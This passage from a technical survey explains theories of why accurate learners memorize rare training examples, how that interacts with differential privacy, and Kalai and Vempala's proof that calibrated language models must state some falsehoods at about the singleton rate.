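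The result doesn't apply to every wrong label. If a mislabeled picture belongs to a subpopulation with many other examples, those examples show the right label, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. According to Feldman, the mislabeled examples in standard datasets are mostly unusual ones, so networks may need to memorize a lot. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, studied linear models with more parameters than examples and also found that whether fitting the training data helps or harms depends on the noise. The noise thresholds at which this changes depend on what is known in advance about the quantities to be learned.

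### From single items to subpopulations

The basic model assumes that the same item can come up again. This is reasonable for facts about people, but a camera will practically never produce the same photograph twice. Changing a classifier's answers on only its exact training images would therefore not affect its accuracy on new ones. Fitting a training photograph affects that accuracy only if it also changes the predictions for similar photographs.

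Feldman calls this link coupling. He treats each subpopulation as one item whose members all have the same label. For a subpopulation with one training example, he compares the learner's predictions on that example with its predictions on a random new member. The coupling strength λ₁ is 1 if the predictions have the same distribution and decreases the more they differ. If the learner always gets the training example wrong, it also gets at least a fraction λ₁ of the subpopulation wrong. Not fitting the example therefore adds λ₁ × τ₁ to the learner's error on average.

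Feldman's theorem applies the factor λ₁ to every learner, but his definition doesn't support this for learners that get the example wrong only some of the time. Suppose a learner mislabels the training photograph half the time and is always right about the rest of the subpopulation. Then λ₁ = 0.5, and the theorem predicts errors on the rest of the subpopulation, but there are none. In general, an error rate of e on the example guarantees only that the error rate on the subpopulation is at least e − (1 − λ₁).

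Coupling is easy to prove for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If the members of each subpopulation resemble each other more than they resemble anything else, λ₁ is 1. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers when the subpopulations are nearly uncorrelated. In his example, this requires the number of measurements per picture to grow roughly as the square of the number of training examples. For deep networks he has only an argument by analogy, since their last layers behave somewhat like both of these methods. (Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, later looked for the effect in networks trained on real images.)

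### Measuring memorization

The theorem is about fitting, which doesn't always require memorization. A learner that knows how to compare numbers would label a pair correctly even without having seen it. To separate the two, Feldman defines the memorization of example i, which has input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

mem(i) = P(the learner predicts yᵢ for xᵢ after training on the whole dataset) − P(the learner predicts yᵢ for xᵢ after training on the dataset without example i)

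He suggests counting a label as memorized if this difference is above a constant such as 0.5. The difference is about zero for the comparison of numbers, and 364/365 for Chen's birthday if the learner stores the date and would otherwise have guessed.

The definition uses the same leave-one-out idea as the Good–Turing estimate. An example left out of training is equivalent to a new one, so the average of mem(i) is the accuracy on training data minus the accuracy on new data (strictly, the accuracy on new data after training on one fewer example). A network that gets 100% of its training images and 70% of new images right therefore has an average memorization of 0.3.

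The probability that a learner fits example i equals the probability that it predicts the label from the rest of the data, plus mem(i). If there are ten equally likely labels and no pattern, the rest of the data gives a 10% chance of being right, so fitting the example with certainty requires mem(i) to be 0.9. The same is true if a pattern exists but is too hard for the learner to find, because the learner can then predict the labels no better than it can predict arbitrary facts.

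This makes it possible to calculate what a limit on memorization costs. Regularization and model compression both impose such limits. So does differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example has much influence on the result. Suppose mem(i) can't exceed 0.5. With ten arbitrary labels, the learner then fits each singleton with a probability of at most 0.6 and gets at least 40% of them wrong. Feldman calculates the cost for three datasets that follow Zipf's law:

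| Subpopulations | Training examples | Optimum | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1% |

The 40% applies to every sample, so the learner can't confine its mistakes to samples where they matter less. These figures still hold after the correction to τ₁.

The limit on memorization adds more error when there are fewer examples or more subpopulations. If a dataset contains 50,000 examples from one group and 10,000 from another, and each group has 5,000 subpopulations, the first two rows of the table apply to the two groups. The same limit adds 1.5 percentage points to the error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one. Feldman suggests that developers could make the added error more even by regularizing or compressing less for the smaller group. They could also relax the privacy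 guarantee for that group, if the gain in accuracy justifies the additional risk to its members.

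## Do experiments and later theory support the need to memorize?

Feldman's theorem is about abstract items whose frequencies come from a known list. Nobody knows the true frequencies of the subpopulations in a collection of photographs, so nobody can check the theorem on one directly. Feldman and Zhang instead tested the theory's predictions that accurate networks should memorize many training labels and that each memorized label should help with a few similar new images. They looked for both effects in the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories) and ImageNet.

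### Training thousands of networks on random subsets

Measuring how much a network memorizes one image requires training it many times with the image and many times without it, because training is partly random. Estimating this for each of 50,000 images with a standard error of 0.1 would take about five million training runs.

Feldman and Zhang needed only 4,000 training runs for CIFAR-100. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training images, so about 2,800 networks trained on any given image and the other 1,200 did not. An image's memorization score is the share of networks trained on it that label it correctly, minus the share of the other networks that do. If 95% of the networks trained on a picture of a bee label it correctly, but only 20% of the others do, its score is 0.75. So few runs are enough because every network is used to score every image. They also trained 4,000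 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet. The standard error of a score is at most about 0.02.

The same networks can be used to measure a training image's influence on a test image. The influence is the share of networks trained with the training image that label the test image correctly, minus the share that do so among networks trained without it.

These scores differ slightly from Feldman's definition, because each network sees only 70% of the data and so has fewer similar images to learn from. Retraining is still reliable, though it takes a lot of computation. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of research on memorization, prefer it to faster approximations, which often agree poorly with the true effect of leaving an example out of a deep network's training.

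### Removing the memorized images

About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images (36%) scored at least 0.25. Memorization mattered much less in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples. The high-scoring images were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled examples.

These shares are weak evidence for the theory. The average score is the accuracy on training images minus the accuracy on new ones, and the CIFAR-100 networks got only about 72% of new images right. If they fitted nearly all their training images, their average score had to be about 0.28, whether or not the memorization was useful. A network that gets 90% of new images right can't have an average above 0.1. Feldman and Zhang used networks less accurate than the best of 2020 because training thousands of better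 ones would have taken too much computation. Their shares therefore don't show how much every accurate network has to memorize.

The removal experiment is more informative. Removing the memorized images, which made up 32% of ImageNet's training set, lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Removing random images probably did less harm because most of them are easy, so the network doesn't need them.

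Memorization seems to help on ImageNet, but less than the idealized examples suggest. Spread over 32% of the n training images, 3.4 points comes to about 0.11/n per image. In Feldman's Zipf example, with ten labels, memorizing a singleton improves accuracy by about 0.42/n on average, four times as much. Many of the memorized ImageNet images may be outliers or have wrong labels, and others had scores well below 1, so the networks often got them right without training on them. Removing an image also removes everything else the network could learn from it, so even 0.11/n may overstate the value of memorizing its label.

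### Matched training and test images

The theory also predicts that a memorized image will help with new members of its own subpopulation and do little for anything else. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
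|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images matched with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the matched test images depend on a single training image, as expected if that image is the only example of its subpopulation. When Feldman and Zhang removed the matched training images from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 matched test images fell from 72% to 45%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removed images had helped almost exclusively with their own matches.

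Some of this effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. Influences above 0.4 nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs usually looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs. The search also used the test set to decide which training images to remove. Those images therefore match that test set unusually well, and removing them would probably reduce accuracy less on a new one.

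As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its earlier layers, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 before. They concluded that most of the memorization happens in the earlier layers, which had already learned to place each memorized image near others of its class. Feldman's analogy between a network's last layer and a simple classifier therefore leaves out most of the memorization.

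### Film reviews

Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, tested the theory on text. Most negative sentences in film reviews contain negative phrases, but a few praise the film at length before criticizing it. Their model represents these sentences as three bell-shaped clusters along a line, with typical negative sentences at −μ, positive ones at μ, and atypical negative ones at 3μ. A linear classifier can split the line at only one point, so it mistakes the atypical negative sentences for positive ones. If half of all sentences are negative and a fraction p of those are typical, its error is at least about (1 − p)/2, or 5% for p = 0.9, however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that can fit a second negative cluster can bring its error close to zero.

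This result concerns models that are too simple and has little bearing on singletons. The simulations mostly used 7,000 training examples with p = 0.9, so the atypical cluster had about 350 of them, and leaving one out would hardly matter. If the cluster were rare enough to have only one example, the difference between the classifiers would be about 1/n. The theorem's error term is far larger, of order √(d/n), where d is the number of measurements per example.

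Bolatov and colleagues then trained a language model, DistilBERT, on 6,920 sentences from real reviews. In one version they adjusted the whole network, and in another only the last layer. The first version was more accurate, and its lead shrank slightly as they removed more of the most memorized sentences from the training set. This fits the theory only loosely, because removing many sentences made both versions worse. The influence results have more support, since Usynin and colleagues report that in large text collections, too, many training examples have an outsized effect on a few specific test examples.

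### Is fitting every label necessary or merely harmless?

A network that fits all its training labels is said to interpolate. Several groups have proved that interpolating methods can reach the lowest possible error even when some labels are wrong. These proofs explain why memorization need not hurt, and it may be just a harmless by-product of the way people train large networks. Feldman and Zhang reply that standard methods that don't interpolate do equally well under the conditions of those proofs, so the proofs give no reason to memorize.

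Bolatov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to assumptions about the data. The proofs they discuss treat each category as a single population with some random mislabeling, so fitting an unusual example can't help with later ones. Whether it helps in practice depends on how many future examples come from rare subpopulations, which is an empirical question.

In a 2017 experiment, Arpit and colleagues found that regularization could make networks worse at fitting random labels without much loss of accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't require memorization. But as Feldman and Zhang point out, the regularized networks still fitted nearly all the real training labels and many of the random ones, so the experiment had not prevented memorization.

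### Shared features and noisy examples

Feldman's calculations assume that the rest of the data gives no clue to a singleton's label, but with photographs it does. A network that has seen red cars and white trucks may recognize its first red truck, and then it has less to memorize.

The memorization scores already allow for this, since the networks trained without an image could still use what they had learned from the other images. More than a third of the images in CIFAR-100 still scored above 0.25. But a network that made better use of shared features would have lower scores. When Feldman and Zhang compared several network designs, the differences in scores closely followed the differences in accuracy. The objection is therefore serious for images, but much weaker for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

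Shared features can also make memorization more valuable. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. Feldman's bound does not include this gain, because in his model an example helps only with its own subpopulation.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that the theory groups atypical examples with noisy ones. Feldman does this deliberately, because a learner in his model can't tell them apart. But real examples may offer clues. Li and colleagues describe tests in which different models agree more in their predictions for valid but rare examples than for outliers, and in which the valid examples also withstand small deliberate changes better. A learner that could use such clues would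 have less reason to memorize outliers, but would still need to memorize the valid rare examples.

### Retaining whole examples

So far, memorizing has meant storing a label. A network could in principle learn that an odd picture shows a bobsled without storing the rest of the picture. But Brown, Bun and colleagues proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks, an accurate model must contain nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including information irrelevant to the task.

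One of their tasks is a simplified version of next-word prediction. Each subpopulation has a reference string of d random bits. An example gives the name of the subpopulation and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the learner must predict the next bit. Suppose one string is 10110010, and the only training example from it is 1011 followed by 0. The learner might later be given 10 and have to predict the next bit, 1, which is the third bit of the training example. It could be tested on any of the other bits instead, so it has to keep all five.

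The proof turns this into a count of bits. If the test question stops within the part of the string that the learner has seen, the training example contains the answer, and otherwise any learner can only guess. Suppose the learner gets a fraction γ of the answerable questions wrong. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to missing information, somebody who has only the model is then uncertain about each stored bit by at most

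h(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1 − γ) log₂(1 − γ)

bits on average. A training example has (d + 1)/2 bits on average, counting its label, so the model must contain at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(γ))

bits of information about it. With d = 1,000 and γ = 1%, this is about 460 of the 500 bits.

Without noise, all of these bits are useful. If each bit in an example has a 10% chance of being flipped, the flipped bits give no information about the true string, but a nearly optimal learner must store them too because it can't identify them. With d = 1,000, describing the flips in an average training example takes about 235 bits even when the true string is known, so about that much of what the model stores about a singleton is noise.

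The main version of the task has n equally common subpopulations and n training examples, so the number of singletons grows with n and the total irrelevant information grows in proportion to n × d. The error in Feldman's coefficient affects the paper's extension to lists of varying frequencies, which uses the coefficient, but not the main version, where every frequency is fixed at 1/n.

In a second task, each example is a long list of yes-or-no features, of which only a few are the same for every member of a subpopulation. From one example, a learner can't tell which features those are. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data of this kind, then recovered on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits by querying the trained models. The proofs for both tasks assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which is not true of real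 language. Brown and colleagues suggest that weaker versions of the results would hold without this assumption.

### What changes with more examples

These bounds apply to subpopulations with a single training example. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied subpopulations with several in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. In their main task, a learner sees n points from a cluster and must then distinguish new members from background points. Each point has d measurements, and the members' measurements are biased slightly towards a hidden center. One measurement gives very little information, but all d together are enough to recognize a new member from a single example.

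They count only excess memorization, which is the information a model has about its training points beyond what it has about the hidden center. Any accurate learner must retain at least a constant times

d/n

bits of this kind. Two members of the cluster resemble each other so weakly that one bit of information about the first gives at most about 1/d bits about the second. Recognizing a new member takes a certain minimum of information about it, so a learner with one example has to store about d bits. The average of n examples lies closer to the center, and a bit about that average gives up to about n/d bits about a new member. The learner can then manage with about d/n bits. It can come close to this minimum by averaging its examples and keeping only about d/n of the measurements, as long as n is not much larger than √d.

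For the task with a few fixed features, the requirement falls faster, roughly as d/4ⁿ. An irrelevant feature rarely takes the same value in every example, so each new example lets the learner discard many of the irrelevant ones.

The need to retain whole examples is therefore greatest for singletons and decreases as similar examples are added. In a long-tailed dataset, some subpopulations always have only a few examples. Feldman and colleagues extend their result to such mixtures and find that memorization per cluster is highest in the clusters with the fewest examples. This extension again relies on Feldman's uncorrected coefficient, but the single-cluster results do not.

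### Memorization without rare subpopulations

A learner may have to memorize for reasons other than long tails. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that choose a vector to minimize an average loss, where the loss is convex (it has no separate valleys in which to get stuck). In one of its examples, which has no labels or subpopulations, each data point is a long list of plus and minus signs, and the learner looks for the direction that agrees best with the data points on average.

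Getting within α of the lowest possible loss takes about 1/α² data points. Attias and colleagues prove that for every learner that achieves this, there is some source of data for which the model reveals on the order of 1/α² bits about which points it was trained on. Each point accounts for at most one bit, so a learner that uses no more data than necessary must reveal a constant fraction of its training set. They also construct an adversary that identifies about 1/α² training points from the model while rarely misclassifying a new point as a training point. If the loss curves strongly enough around its minimum, both the data required and the number of identifiable points fall to about 1/α.

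The result requires more measurements per example than about the square of the number of examples. It is also weaker than Feldman's in one respect, because the difficult source can be different for each learner, while Feldman averages over sources that don't depend on the learner. A learner with plenty of data can use a random subset of it, so the number of identifiable points need not grow with the dataset. The theorem suggests that memorization is a common consequence of accurate learning from high-dimensional data, but it is not evidence that long tails cause memorization.

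### What differential privacy costs rare groups

In the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

If a singleton has an arbitrary label, with ten equally likely options, a model trained without the example gets it right 10% of the time. Under the guarantee with ε = 1, a model trained with it can be right at most e × 10%, or about 27%, of the time. For two examples from the same subpopulation, the factor is e², and the limit rises to 74%. With three, the limit is about 95.5%, because the guarantee also covers wrong answers, and their probability can't fall below 90% divided by e³, or about 4.5%. In the Zipf example, where singletons account for 8% of future draws, they alone would add almost 6 percentage points to the error.

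As in Feldman's example of two groups, the same differential privacy guarantee will usually reduce accuracy more for the group with fewer training examples. Feldman and Zhang note that Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov had already reported in 2019 that differential privacy affects the accuracy of some groups more than others. Li and colleagues similarly criticize privacy methods that suppress noisy examples, because these methods can also discard the atypical examples that a fair model needs.

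The loss of accuracy depends heavily on ε. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so the guarantee alone would not prevent a model from storing one person's birthday, though an actual private training method might. The usual method limits the effect of each example on every training step and adds random noise, which also makes common patterns harder to learn. The long-tail theory predicts that accuracy on a rare group will drop after private training, but lost memorization may therefore explain only part of the drop.

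## Why must a calibrated language model state some falsehoods?

Memorizing every singleton gives a learner no information about the items missing from its data. Feldman's learner has to guess about a missing item only when a test includes it, whereas a calibrated language model has to make statements about missing items even unprompted. Kalai and Vempala proved that almost all of these statements are false in a paper for the 2024 theory conference STOC. Their theorem covers text that a model generates without a prompt.

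### A world of lunches

In Kalai and Vempala's full example, Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because it had good reviews.

Suppose that 1,000 people each eat one lunch a day for 620 days. Each lunch can be any of 100 foods, eaten in any of 100 places for any of 100 reasons. Each of the 620,000 lunches then has a million possible descriptions, only one of which is true. The training text has a million documents, each correctly describing a lunch chosen at random. About 20% of the lunches never appear in the text, and about 20% of the documents are singletons.

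The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Each document states at most one arbitrary fact.
2. The training text contains no errors, and every true statement has some chance of appearing in it.
3. False statements far outnumber true ones. The number of true statements is at most e^(−s) times the number of false ones, where a larger s means that truths are rarer. In the lunch example, e^(−s) is about one in a million.
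4. The world is regular. Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and they all have the same expected frequency in real text.

Kalai and Vempala note that dropping the assumption of error-free text would complicate the notation without changing the results. But the assumption gives "true" an unusual meaning. Das and Srivastava explain that a statement counts as a fact in this framework if the source of the training text could produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia would never contain, even if the statement were true.

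The regularity assumption makes the facts arbitrary, because under it the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true. Facts can still differ in how common they are. In one regular world that Kalai and Vempala describe, the true statements are a random set, ranked in random order, and their frequencies follow a power law. Some facts are then thousands of times more common than others, but a learner can't tell in advance which ones.

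### Calibration of whole statements

Kalai and Vempala's test for groups of equally probable statements, which they call generative calibration, also measures how far a model falls short. For each group B, let g(B) be the share of the model's output that falls in the group and p(B) the share of real text that does. The model is calibrated if the two are equal for every group. Otherwise its miscalibration is

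½ × Σ |p(B) − g(B)|

where the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose a model is trained on correct notices for five residents of the birthday town. It prints each of those five notices 14% of the time and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the 18,245 other possible notices. The notices then form two groups, with total probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the newspaper devotes 65% of its notices to the five residents and 35% to everyone else, the miscalibration is ½ × (5% + 5%), or 5%. Ada's notices are more common than Chen's, but this doesn't affect the miscalibration because both are in the same group.

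Real models rarely give two statements exactly the same probability, so Kalai and Vempala also group statements by ranges of probability. They compare the model's probability for each statement with the average true probability in its group. The theorem holds for any grouping that depends only on the model's own probabilities.

Calibrated models can differ widely in how often they are wrong. A model that prints all 18,250 possible notices equally often is perfectly calibrated, because the notices form a single group whose total is 100% in both the model and the newspaper, but 99.7% of its notices are false. A model that matched the newspaper exactly would also be calibrated and would never print a falsehood. The floor therefore depends on how much information the learner lacks, as well as on calibration. Under regularity, a learner can match the newspaper only by luck.

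### Why words are the wrong unit

Researchers had often measured the calibration of language models one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala point out that this measure reveals little about facts, because people can express any fact in many ways. Trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated at the word level, so a theorem about word-level calibration would have to cover them too. But they mostly produce gibberish, so hallucination was never much of a problem with them.

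A good score on the usual training measure doesn't force a model to hallucinate either. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that writes only "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Fewer than 1% of its outputs can be hallucinations, yet its score is worse than the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. But this model is badly miscalibrated, because real documents hardly ever consist of only "yay".

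In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used trivia and mathematics questions to test whether real base models are calibrated for meanings. They drew 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped those with the same meaning. They then checked whether the most common answer's share of the 50 matched how often such answers were right. For example, if the most common answer made up 70% of the 50, it should be right for 70% of such questions.

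In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many models given further training were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up much less than 100% of their sampled answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result for base models by the familiar argument that correcting a miscalibration would improve the training score. They add that training should find such an improvement if the model's internal state contains a good estimate of which answer it will give before it produces the first word. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvements remain. It is still a conjecture that training finds them all.

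The experiments are good but indirect evidence that Kalai and Vempala's condition holds, because they checked only the most common answer to each question. Generative calibration covers everything a model might write unprompted, including billions of statements that are each extremely unlikely. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring generative calibration may be computationally infeasible for many models.

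### The bound

Their simplest result, Corollary 1, states that for any training algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of world and training data,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The hallucination rate is the share of generated documents that state a falsehood, and n is the number of training documents. Because n includes documents that state no arbitrary fact, a corpus with many of them has a lower singleton rate.

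In the lunch example, the singleton rate is 0.20, n is one million and e^(−s) is 10^(−6). Suppose the miscalibration is 0.02, and take δ = 0.01 for 99% confidence. Then

0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 ≈ 0.17

At least 17% of the documents the model generates will describe a lunch that never happened. The last term, 0.0062, allows for error in estimating the missing mass from the singleton rate. The term 0.0003 allows for the chance that some of the model's guesses are right.

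That allowance can be much larger for facts with few wrong alternatives. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so e^(−s) is 1/364. At 99% confidence, the term 3e^(−s)/δ is then about 0.82, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound unless the singleton rate is above 82%. More data does not shrink this term, but lowering the confidence to 90% reduces it to 0.08. Birthdays are the standard illustration of the theorem, but they fit it less well than lunches do. The large allowance comes from a crude step in the proof, and a sharper argument for birthdays gives a much better bound (see below).

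### Different kinds of facts

The bound also applies to each kind of fact separately. With ten kinds of facts, the sum of the two error terms in the lunch example grows only from about 0.65 to 1 percentage point. Suppose posts about meals make up 10% of the training documents and half of these posts are singletons. The singleton rate for meals is then 5% of all documents, so false posts about meals must make up nearly 5% of a well-calibrated model's output. If the model also writes about meals 10% of the time, roughly half of its posts about them will be false.

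References to books and articles, by contrast, should rarely be singletons, because authors want people to find their work. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, a university website and several indexes. The minimum error rate for references should therefore be low. Yet Kalai called them "a notorious source of hallucinations" in the conference talk *When calibration goes awry*, so one of the best-known kinds of hallucination needs another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles. Invented references may also be easier to prevent, because the correct ones are mostly in the training data.

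### The proof

The proof treats the training data as fixed and the rest of the world as still undecided. This is valid because it gives the same probabilities as choosing the world first and then drawing the data from it. Once the data are fixed, so is the model, but any unseen statement could still be true or false.

Let U be the set of unseen statements, F the true ones and H the false ones. Every false statement is unseen, because the training text contains no errors. The model's hallucination rate is therefore its total output of unseen statements minus the part that is true:

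g(H) = g(U) − g(U and F)

The next step is to show that g(U) can't be much smaller than the missing mass, p(U). A calibrated model gives each group its true total probability, so this would follow immediately if every group contained only seen statements or only unseen ones. But a group can contain both. The model then divides the total equally among the group's members, so some of the probability that belongs to unseen truths can go to seen statements instead.

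This loss is small because unseen statements far outnumber seen ones. In the lunch example, the learner has seen about 496,000 true descriptions, and about 620 billion descriptions are unseen. By regularity, each unseen statement has the same expected frequency, at most 1 divided by the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala show that the expected loss is at most this frequency times the number of seen statements, and so at most e^(−s).

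The last quantity to bound is g(U and F), the share of the model's output that consists of unseen truths. By regularity, each unseen statement has the same probability of being true, again at most e^(−s). The expected value of g(U and F) is therefore at most e^(−s), however the model divides its probability among the unseen statements.

The sum of the two allowances averages at most 2e^(−s). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity is rarely many times larger than its average, so the sum exceeds 3e^(−s)/δ with probability at most 2δ/3. The remaining δ/3 covers the error in replacing the missing mass with the singleton rate, which gives the bound.

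Markov's inequality is too crude to give a useful bound for birthdays. It uses only the average, so the bound must also cover a model that gives unseen truths a total probability that is nearly always zero and occasionally very large.

### A model that reaches the floor

Could a cleverer proof show that calibrated models must hallucinate much more than this? Kalai and Vempala rule it out with a very simple algorithm:

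1. Memorize every statement in the training data and compute the singleton rate.
2. With probability equal to the singleton rate, output an unseen statement, chosen uniformly at random.
3. Otherwise output a seen statement, also chosen uniformly at random.

The model described earlier for the birthday town prints unseen notices 30% of the time. Of the 18,245 unseen notices, 18,200 are false, so about 29.9% of the model's output is false.

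The algorithm's hallucination rate cannot exceed the singleton rate, because it outputs unseen statements only at that rate. Its miscalibration is at most the difference between the singleton rate and the missing mass, because the algorithm has at most two groups. With a million documents, this difference is under 0.75 percentage points with 99% confidence. Therefore, no general lower bound on hallucination for nearly calibrated models can be much higher than the singleton rate.

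Kalai and Vempala say the algorithm is neither efficient nor a good language model. It writes about Chen as often as about Ada, and most of its unseen statements would be useless as predictions. The model that prints all 18,250 notices equally often shows that the algorithm also does not limit how often other calibrated models are wrong.

### When unseen statements are not equally likely

Even the lunch example isn't strictly regular. Once a document reports what Alexa ate on Tuesday, the other 999,999 descriptions of that lunch must be false. Likewise, learning Chen's birthday rules out the other 364 dates.

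Kalai and Vempala therefore introduce a weaker assumption. A world is r-regular if no unseen statement is more than r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, and if the same limit applies to expected frequencies. With r = 1, this is ordinary regularity. For larger r, the term 3e^(−s)/δ in the bound becomes 3re^(−s)/δ.

In the lunch example, about 20% of the lunches are unreported, and each description of an unreported lunch has a one in a million chance of being true. The other 80% of unseen descriptions have no chance of being true, so the average chance is 0.2 in a million and r is about 5. In the birthday town, r is only about 1.1 because the ten notices rule out just 1,820 of the 18,245 unseen descriptions.

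With the same miscalibration and confidence as before, the floor for the lunches depends on r as follows:

| r | Subtracted for lucky guesses | Floor on hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 points | 17.4% |
| 5 | 0.15 points | 17.2% |
| 100 | 3 points | 14.4% |
| 500 | 15 points | 2.4% |
| 600 | 18 points | none |

Ruling out the alternatives to known facts therefore raises r very little here. It could raise r more if the training data covered nearly everything. If only one of the 620,000 lunches were unreported, r would be about 620,000. The formal definition requires the limit to hold for every possible training set, including that one, but Kalai and Vempala note that holding with high probability would be enough.

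Predictable habits are a more serious problem for the bound. Suppose a man eats the same lunch in the same place for the same reason every day, and the training text covers all his lunches except Thursday's. The unseen statement that he did the same on Thursday is almost certainly true, which makes it about five million times as likely as the average unseen statement. So r is about five million, and the bound is useless.

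One man with fixed habits can hardly change the true minimum error rate that much. The bound collapses because r depends on the most likely unseen statement, and the proof allows for a model that gives that statement all the probability it assigns to unseen statements. A calibrated model couldn't do that, since real text mentions this lunch only about once in 620,000 documents, but this part of the proof doesn't use calibration.

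The practical solution is to leave predictable eaters out of the set of statements, as Kalai and Vempala do, and apply the theorem to everyone else. If a quarter of the singletons are about people with fixed habits, the singleton rate for the remaining lunches is 15% instead of 20%, and the lower bound on errors falls accordingly. Someone must decide in advance which facts are arbitrary, and Kalai and Vempala admit that regularity may fail for mildly systematic facts. Facts can also overlap. If Alexa had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria on Tuesday, then she has eaten at Salumeria, even if no document records it.

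### Educated guesses

Many facts are only partly predictable. A chemist may have good reasons to expect that an untested compound has some property and still be wrong half the time. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the original assumptions almost rule out such informed guesses. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and nearly all are false, no model can produce new truths at a noticeable rate.

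The unseen statements can therefore be divided into two sets. Most remain arbitrary, but a smaller set, the frontier, contains statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. Each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true. A model that makes frontier statements will therefore produce, on average, between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) truths for every falsehood. If each statement has a 50% chance of being true, the model will average one falsehood for each new truth.

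Suppose that 20% of a calibrated model's output is unseen, that half of this comes from the frontier, and that frontier statements have a 50% chance of being true. Then 5% of the output is new truths and 15% is falsehoods. With no frontier, nearly all of the 20% would be false. If all the unseen output came from a frontier where statements had a 90% chance of being true, only 2% of the model's output would be false.

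The lower bound on the rate of falsehoods is close to the missing mass only when the unseen facts are almost entirely arbitrary. Where patterns help, a model can state fewer falsehoods, but it will still state some as long as it makes guesses that the data neither confirm nor rule out. The missing mass that leads to hallucination also contains every possible discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the expected rate of discovery, and both rise with the singleton rate.

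### Whether a model must hallucinate, and how much

Kalai and Vempala's bound covers both whether a calibrated model must hallucinate and how often. Das and Srivastava separate these questions using the innovation rate, g(U) in the proof's notation. They assume that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but assume nothing about how frequent those statements would be. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen statements.

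The first answer has a short proof. An unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. So if a model gives a nonzero probability to an unseen statement, there is at least a 1 − K/|U| probability that the statement is false and the model therefore hallucinates. In the lunch example, this bound is about 99.9999%.

A calibrated model always innovates if there is any missing mass, meaning that some true statement occurs in real text but was not seen in training. That statement's group then has a positive total probability, so the model must give every statement in the group, including the unseen one, a positive probability. Calibration thus leads to hallucination by making the model innovate. A miscalibrated model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate too, so giving up calibration removes hallucination only if the model also stops innovating.

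This result doesn't show how often the model hallucinates, which matters much more in practice, because it counts any positive probability of hallucinating, however small. Kalai and Vempala note that language models commonly give every possible text some probability. Such models hallucinate in this sense whatever their training data.

On the rate, Das and Srivastava prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

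hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

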